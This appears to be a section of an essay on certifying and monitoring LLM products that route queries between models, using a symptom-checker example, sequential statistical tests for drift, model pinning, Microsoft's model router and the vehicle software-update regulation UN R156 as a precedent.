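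Applying a system-level rule requires knowing what the system is for. Schnurr points out that the idea of substantial modification depends on an assessed baseline, which general assistants lack. He describes a company that gives all its staff a general assistant, which some then use to compare job candidates. If this use made the assistant high-risk, almost every business with a chatbot could become the provider of a high-risk system. If it did not, a company could avoid the rules by never stating a purpose.

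The EU is right to have both kinds of rule, because they suit different dangers. The risk that an AI helps with weapons or hacking is best controlled at the model, and the risk that it misses a heart attack is best controlled in the product that gives the advice. The largest gap is between the two, as when someone asks a general assistant about an abnormal liver test. The model rules are aimed at catastrophes, and the high-risk rules probably don't apply because the company never offered the assistant as a medical device. The router can then send the question to the weakest model in the pool, and none of the laws described here would require anyone to have tested that route.

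## Keeping an approval valid after release

AI laws mostly apply when a company releases or changes something, but a routed product can become more dangerous even when its maker has changed nothing.

Suppose the symptom checker is still running in June with January's models, router and threshold. A pharmacy chain then adds a link to it in its phone app. The new users type short, casual messages, which the router tends to rate as easy, and B's share of urgent messages rises from 10% to 30%. The product now gives unsafe advice on

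$$0.7 \times 1\% + 0.3 \times 10\% = 3.7\%$$

of urgent messages, nearly double January's 1.9% and above the 3% limit.

### What to watch

Most of the figures a maker might check would look normal:

| Figure | January | June |
|---|---|---|
| Versions of A, B and the router | As certified | As certified |
| B's share of all messages | 67% | 68% |
| A's failure rate on urgent messages | 1% | 1% |
| B's failure rate on urgent messages | 10% | 10% |
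| B's share of urgent messages | 10% | 30% |
| Product's failure rate on urgent messages | 1.9% | 3.7% |

B's share of all messages hides the shift, as it did with the good and bad routers, so the maker needs the share of traffic on each route for each kind of message, and the failure rate on each route. Outages, used-up allowances and switches partway through a conversation should count as separate routes. Any of these figures could be a safety performance indicator.

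*Drift-Aware LLM Routing with Sparse Contexts and Shared Budgets* (2026) distinguishes changes in the prompts from changes in how well a model handles them. Prompts can change even if the model is frozen, while updating the model changes how well it handles them. A router adds another problem because it can send new prompts to a weaker model. In the pharmacy example, the new messages are no harder for either model, but more of the urgent ones go to model B.

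The mix of queries also needs monitoring. If the pharmacy's customers start asking about their children, those questions fall outside a certificate that covers only adults, even if the advice is good.

Logs record the route and versions for every message, but someone has to work out which messages were urgent. If the product gets 100,000 messages a week and doctors sort a random 1% of them, they would find about 50 urgent ones. The maker could use the same sample to compare A's and B's answers in the background, as suggested earlier for finding missed emergencies. *Drift-Aware LLM Routing* proposes experiments that audit between 1% and 30% of requests in this way and measure how much extra computing each improvement in routing requires.

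### Checking continuously without extra false alarms

The maker will want to check these figures every day, but repeated testing produces false alarms. The nightly test of B discussed under medical devices gives a false alarm on about 1% of nights, or almost four times a year, and staff may start to ignore the alarms.

An ordinary statistical test controls the chance of a false alarm for a single look at the data. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, simulated a standard confidence bound with a 10% error rate. The error rate stayed within 10% when they checked the bound once, but quickly exceeded it when they recalculated the bound as data came in. Dividing the permitted error among all the looks restores the guarantee, but makes the test slower to detect real problems.

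Their alternative raises an alarm when

$$L_t > U_0 + \varepsilon$$

$U_0$ is an upper bound on the failure rate before release, $\varepsilon$ is the rise the maker will tolerate, and $L_t$ is a lower bound on the failure rate since release, after $t$ results. The method limits the chance that $L_t$ is ever wrong, however often the maker checks it. If each bound has a 5% chance of being wrong, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 10%.

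The rule excludes harmless changes, and it is hard to guess from appearances which changes are harmful. Podkopaev and Ramdas trained a small network to read handwritten digits, then distorted the images in several ways. Only one distortion, moving the digits, consistently caused serious errors, although to a person it looked the mildest.

When the limit is a fixed number, the maker can use a simpler test based on the same mathematics. The symptom checker's safety case allows B at most 12% of urgent messages. Start a score at 1 and update it after each urgent message in the sample:

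$$S_t = S_{t-1} \times \begin{cases} q/c & \text{if the message went to B} \\ (1-q)/(1-c) & \text{if it went to A} \end{cases}$$

Here $c$ is the 12% limit and $q$ is a higher share that the maker wants to detect quickly, say 24%. Each urgent message that goes to B doubles the score, and each one that goes to A multiplies it by about 0.864.

The score behaves like the money of a gambler who bets that B's share is above 12%. If the share is exactly 12%, the bets are fair, and if it is lower, the gambler tends to lose. Ville's inequality implies that someone who starts with £1 and plays only fair or losing games has at most a one in 20 chance of ever reaching £20. If the share is 12% or lower, an alarm set at a score of 20 therefore has at most a 5% chance of ever going off, even if the maker checks after every message.

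If three of the first 30 urgent messages go to B, the score is about 0.15. If nine do, it is

$$2^9 \times 0.864^{21} \approx 24$$

and the alarm goes off. With B's share at 30%, this takes about 30 urgent messages on average, which is less than a week of sampling. Applying the same kind of test to the product's failure rate would take about 3,800 urgent messages, or nearly a year and a half, because 3.7% is so close to the 3% limit. That is a strong argument for monitoring routes as well as bad outcomes.

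The score shrinks while nothing is wrong, which delays its response to a later problem. After 1,000 urgent messages at the normal 10% share, it would need over 600 more at 30% to reach 20. Podkopaev and Ramdas deal with this by starting a new test at every observation and raising an alarm as soon as any of these tests would. For this score, that is the same as resetting it to 1 whenever it falls below 1.

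The restarts weaken the guarantee, so there will eventually be a false alarm. If the alarm level is 10,000, though, the average wait for one is at least 10,000 urgent messages, or almost four years. The test would still detect a rise to 30% after about 90 urgent messages, in less than two weeks.

An outage needs different treatment, because it sends every urgent message to B for a while. Five in a row would take the score from 1 to 32, even if B's long-run share were within the limit. Podkopaev and Ramdas also give a bound on the running average that allows the rate to vary over time, but a long good record can keep that average low despite recent trouble. After 10,000 urgent messages at 10%, B could receive 30% of the next 1,100 before the average passed 12%. I would use the resetting score for daily monitoring and investigate outages separately.

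Failure rates are harder to monitor than routes because doctors have to judge the advice. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, combine many machine judgements with a few human ones. In its simplest form, their estimate of the failure rate is

$$\hat h = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \tilde z_j + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (z_i - \tilde z_i)$$

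where $\tilde z$ is 1 if an AI judge calls an answer unsafe and $z$ is 1 if the doctors do. Suppose the judge marks 2% of 5,000 urgent answers as unsafe. On another 200, it marks four and the doctors mark six. The judge has missed one percentage point, so the corrected estimate is 3%.

The correction removes the judge's average bias and the limit on false alarms holds no matter how inaccurate the judge is, but a poor judge saves the doctors little work. In the researchers' experiments, which included monitoring a language model, the method detected harmful shifts sooner than using human labels alone.

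### After an alarm

An alarm shows that something has probably gone wrong, but not what. The maker should first limit the harm, usually by restricting the router. For the symptom checker, that could mean sending every message that might be urgent to A. If A has enough capacity and handles the extra messages as well as its usual ones, unsafe advice falls to about 1% of urgent messages. If A is overloaded, the product can show the doctors' fixed message instead. The logs can then help the maker choose a lasting response:

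| What the records show | Probable cause | Response |
|---|---|---|
| B gets more urgent messages, with no new versions | Users write differently, or A is out of service more often | Keep the restriction and retrain the router or add capacity |
| B fails more often after an update | The new B is worse | Return to the old B |
| B fails more often, with no recorded update | Harder messages, or an unannounced change by the supplier | Compare B's answers with stored ones from January |
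| Many users or topics are outside the certificate | The product has a new use | Block that use or reopen the assessment |

In the pharmacy example, the maker can't return to an earlier version because there isn't one. After a bad update there is, but the maker has to restore a combination that someone has tested. If it retrained the router to suit the new B, putting back only the old B would create a third product that nobody has assessed.

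The certifier should reopen the assessment if the maker can't bring the product back within its limits, or if the fix is not covered by the certificate. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) recommends writing down in advance what counts as unacceptable breakage and what will happen when a test finds it. Possible responses include changing the prompt, switching to a fallback and validating the system again. This is sensible because a company under commercial pressure may otherwise find reasons to keep the product running.

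*Recursive Governance* (2026) proposes a stricter rule for AI agents. When a supplier releases a new model version, the company immediately suspends the affected agent until it passes a new validation. Agents in the first two risk tiers can't get a waiver. The argument is that ordinary change control would miss a supplier's release because it isn't a change inside the company. Suspension is reasonable for the symptom checker, provided users get the fixed message and not an error, but it would be excessive for a product that summarises meetings.

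### Pinning

Pinning means fixing the exact version of a model or limiting the router to a fixed list of models. Its main benefit is that the models in use remain the ones the certifier tested. It doesn't keep the users the same, so it would not have prevented June's problem.

A pinned product also misses improvements. OpenAI's October 2025 update to ChatGPT greatly improved its responses to people with signs of psychosis or mania, and anyone who stayed with the August model would have kept the old behaviour. A product that kept the original biology classifier for Claude Fable 5 would still send questions about lab results to a weaker model.

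The symptom checker shows roughly how large each risk can be. Suppose a new B would fail on 6% of urgent messages instead of 10%. Keeping the old B would then lead to about 40 extra unsafe answers for every 10,000 urgent messages the product handles. If the new B instead failed on 20%, adopting it untested would lead to about 100 extra. On average, adopting it untested would reduce unsafe answers if the chance of the bad outcome were below about 29%. But the maker can avoid this gamble by testing the new B while the old one keeps answering. Pinning then delays an improvement mostly by the length of the test.

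Pinned models also get retired. KBY Technologies' *Microsoft Foundry Retires 29 Models by 31 January 2027* lists 29 models due to stop working on Microsoft's AI platform in the eight weeks from 7 December 2026. Fifteen are full releases, not previews, and Microsoft's schedule lists no replacement for 20 of the 29. A maker that depends on one of those 20 has to choose a successor, test it and perhaps get a new approval before its retirement date.

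One way to shorten that work is to run the old and new versions on the same messages. *RADE* (2026) suggests measuring the share of requests for which the outcome changes:

$$D = \Pr\big[g_{\text{old}}(x) \ne g_{\text{new}}(x)\big]$$

For the symptom checker, $g(x)$ would be one of its three recommendations. If 4% of 1,000 recommendations change, doctors can review those 40 messages first. Some recommendations would change even between two runs of the same version, because models are partly random, so the maker should measure this variation too. The comparison can't replace the safety tests, since it misses every message on which both versions give the same bad advice. *RADE* also warns that the wording of an answer can get worse without changing the outcome.

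*An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2024) presents a sequential version of such a comparison, with an adjustable tolerance for small differences. The test detected changes in toxicity and translation quality with hundreds of prompts. A maker could use it if they suspect that a supplier has quietly replaced a pinned model.

For a product that could miss a heart attack, pinning is the better default. The maker should schedule a review of each pin well before the model is retired, and agree with the certifier on which emergency fixes can go in immediately. Sending more messages to A is a good candidate for such a fix, as long as the January tests covered A on those messages.

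### Microsoft's model router in November 2026

Microsoft's router shows how much work pinning leaves to the customer. The version dated 18 November 2025 once had 18 models, according to Microsoft's earlier documentation. Microsoft's catalogue now lists 43 under the same version label, including one dated 26 October 2026. A customer's control over this pool depends on how it sets the router up:

| Set-up | Models that may answer | When Microsoft adds a model |
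|---|---|---|
| Auto (preview) | The general pool | The router can presumably start using it |
| Deployment with default settings | The full supported pool | The router can start using it without any action by the customer |
| Deployment with a chosen subset | Only the models on the list | It stays out until the customer adds it |
| Direct deployment of one model | That model | Nothing changes, because there is no router |

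Claude models are an exception in the default set-up, because the customer has to deploy them separately before the router can choose them.

To use auto, the newest option, a developer only has to write "auto" where the model's name would go, according to Microsoft's *Model router in Foundry Models* (November 2026). A customer who wants its own subset of models or routing mode still needs a deployment, so auto is a poor fit for a certified product, even though it is the easiest way to start.

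Microsoft advises customers to use the subset as a "compliance gate", adding only models that their security team has approved. An administrator can also restrict which models developers may include. If a model fails, the router looks for a replacement only within the subset, so an outage shouldn't send queries to an untested model. Microsoft recommends including at least two models so that a replacement is available. For customers who need the same model every time, it recommends deploying that model directly.

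A customer's chosen subset fixes which models the router can use, but probably not the routing rule. Microsoft adds features to the current version of the router without changing the version label. The router also recalibrates when a customer edits the subset, so removing one model could change how it divides queries among the rest. Customers who have selected automatic updates will also move to the next version when it comes out.

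Another preview feature, session affinity, affects testing. To save money, the router may keep a conversation on its current model while that model probably still has the earlier text stored. This should reduce mid-conversation switches, but the route may then depend on how long the user waited before replying. A tester who replays the conversation without those pauses could get a different model.

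Microsoft provides the records needed for monitoring. It labels every response with the model that wrote it, and customers can view Microsoft's usage metrics separately for each model. Customers have to work out for themselves which messages were urgent.

### A legal model from vehicle software

Car regulators already have a way to connect a changing product to a fixed approval. In many countries, an authority must approve a type of vehicle before anyone can sell it, which is called type approval. The UN Economic Commission for Europe's *UN Regulation No 156* (2021) took effect in January 2021 and covers software updates to vehicles. Zastrow (2021), in a presentation for the carmaker Stellantis, says the regulation aims to ensure that a vehicle's software "is and stays compliant" with its type approval.

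The manufacturer must have a software update management system, a set of procedures for planning, checking and recording updates. According to UL Solutions, the manufacturer uses these procedures to track hardware and software versions, identify which software matters for type approval, and work out how the parts depend on each other. If an update fails or stops halfway, the manufacturer must be able to restore the previous state. The software company itemis says the rules also cover updates that a mechanic installs by cable.

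The regulation connects updates to approvals through an identifier called the RXSWIN, short for "Regulation X Software Identification Number". The X stands for the number of the relevant regulation, so steering, under Regulation No. 79, has an R79SWIN. The manufacturer defines the identifier, which, according to UL Solutions, represents the software relevant to type approval. An inspector can read it from the vehicle. The manufacturer must be able to show at any time which software versions the identifier covers, and must check for every update whether the existing approval still holds or needs an extension.

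A similar identifier for the symptom checker would have to cover everything that could change the safety of its advice:

| Part | What the identifier would cover |
|---|---|
| Models | Exact versions of A and B, with their thinking levels, length limits and randomness |
| Router | Its version, its threshold or approved range of thresholds, and which text it receives |
| Fallback | The rules for outages, allowances and safety flags, and which model takes over |
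| Safeguards | Versions and thresholds of any classifiers or monitors |
| Instructions and tools | The system prompt, the limit to three recommendations, and any access to medical records |

A new colour scheme for the app would not need a new number. February's higher threshold would need one unless the approved range included it. March's new B would also need one. For a change under a predetermined change control plan, the maker could issue the new number itself after the agreed tests. If the router learns continuously, the number could stand for its approved limits, while the logs record the exact version behind each answer.

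Microsoft's version label doesn't work like this, so a medical product built on the default settings could not honestly use it as an approval number.

The identifier would be harder to verify than a car's. A car's software is stored in the car, but B may run on a supplier's computers, so the maker can usually only repeat the version the supplier reports. Hardware attestation could provide better evidence. The identifier would also have stayed the same throughout the pharmacy example, because it covers the product and not its users.

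Car regulators are still working out how to treat parts from other companies. GlobalAutoRegs reports that in May 2026 a UN group set up a smaller team to develop approvals for individual components, and had not yet decided how the RXSWIN should apply to them. Makers of routed products face much the same problem with models they buy from suppliers.
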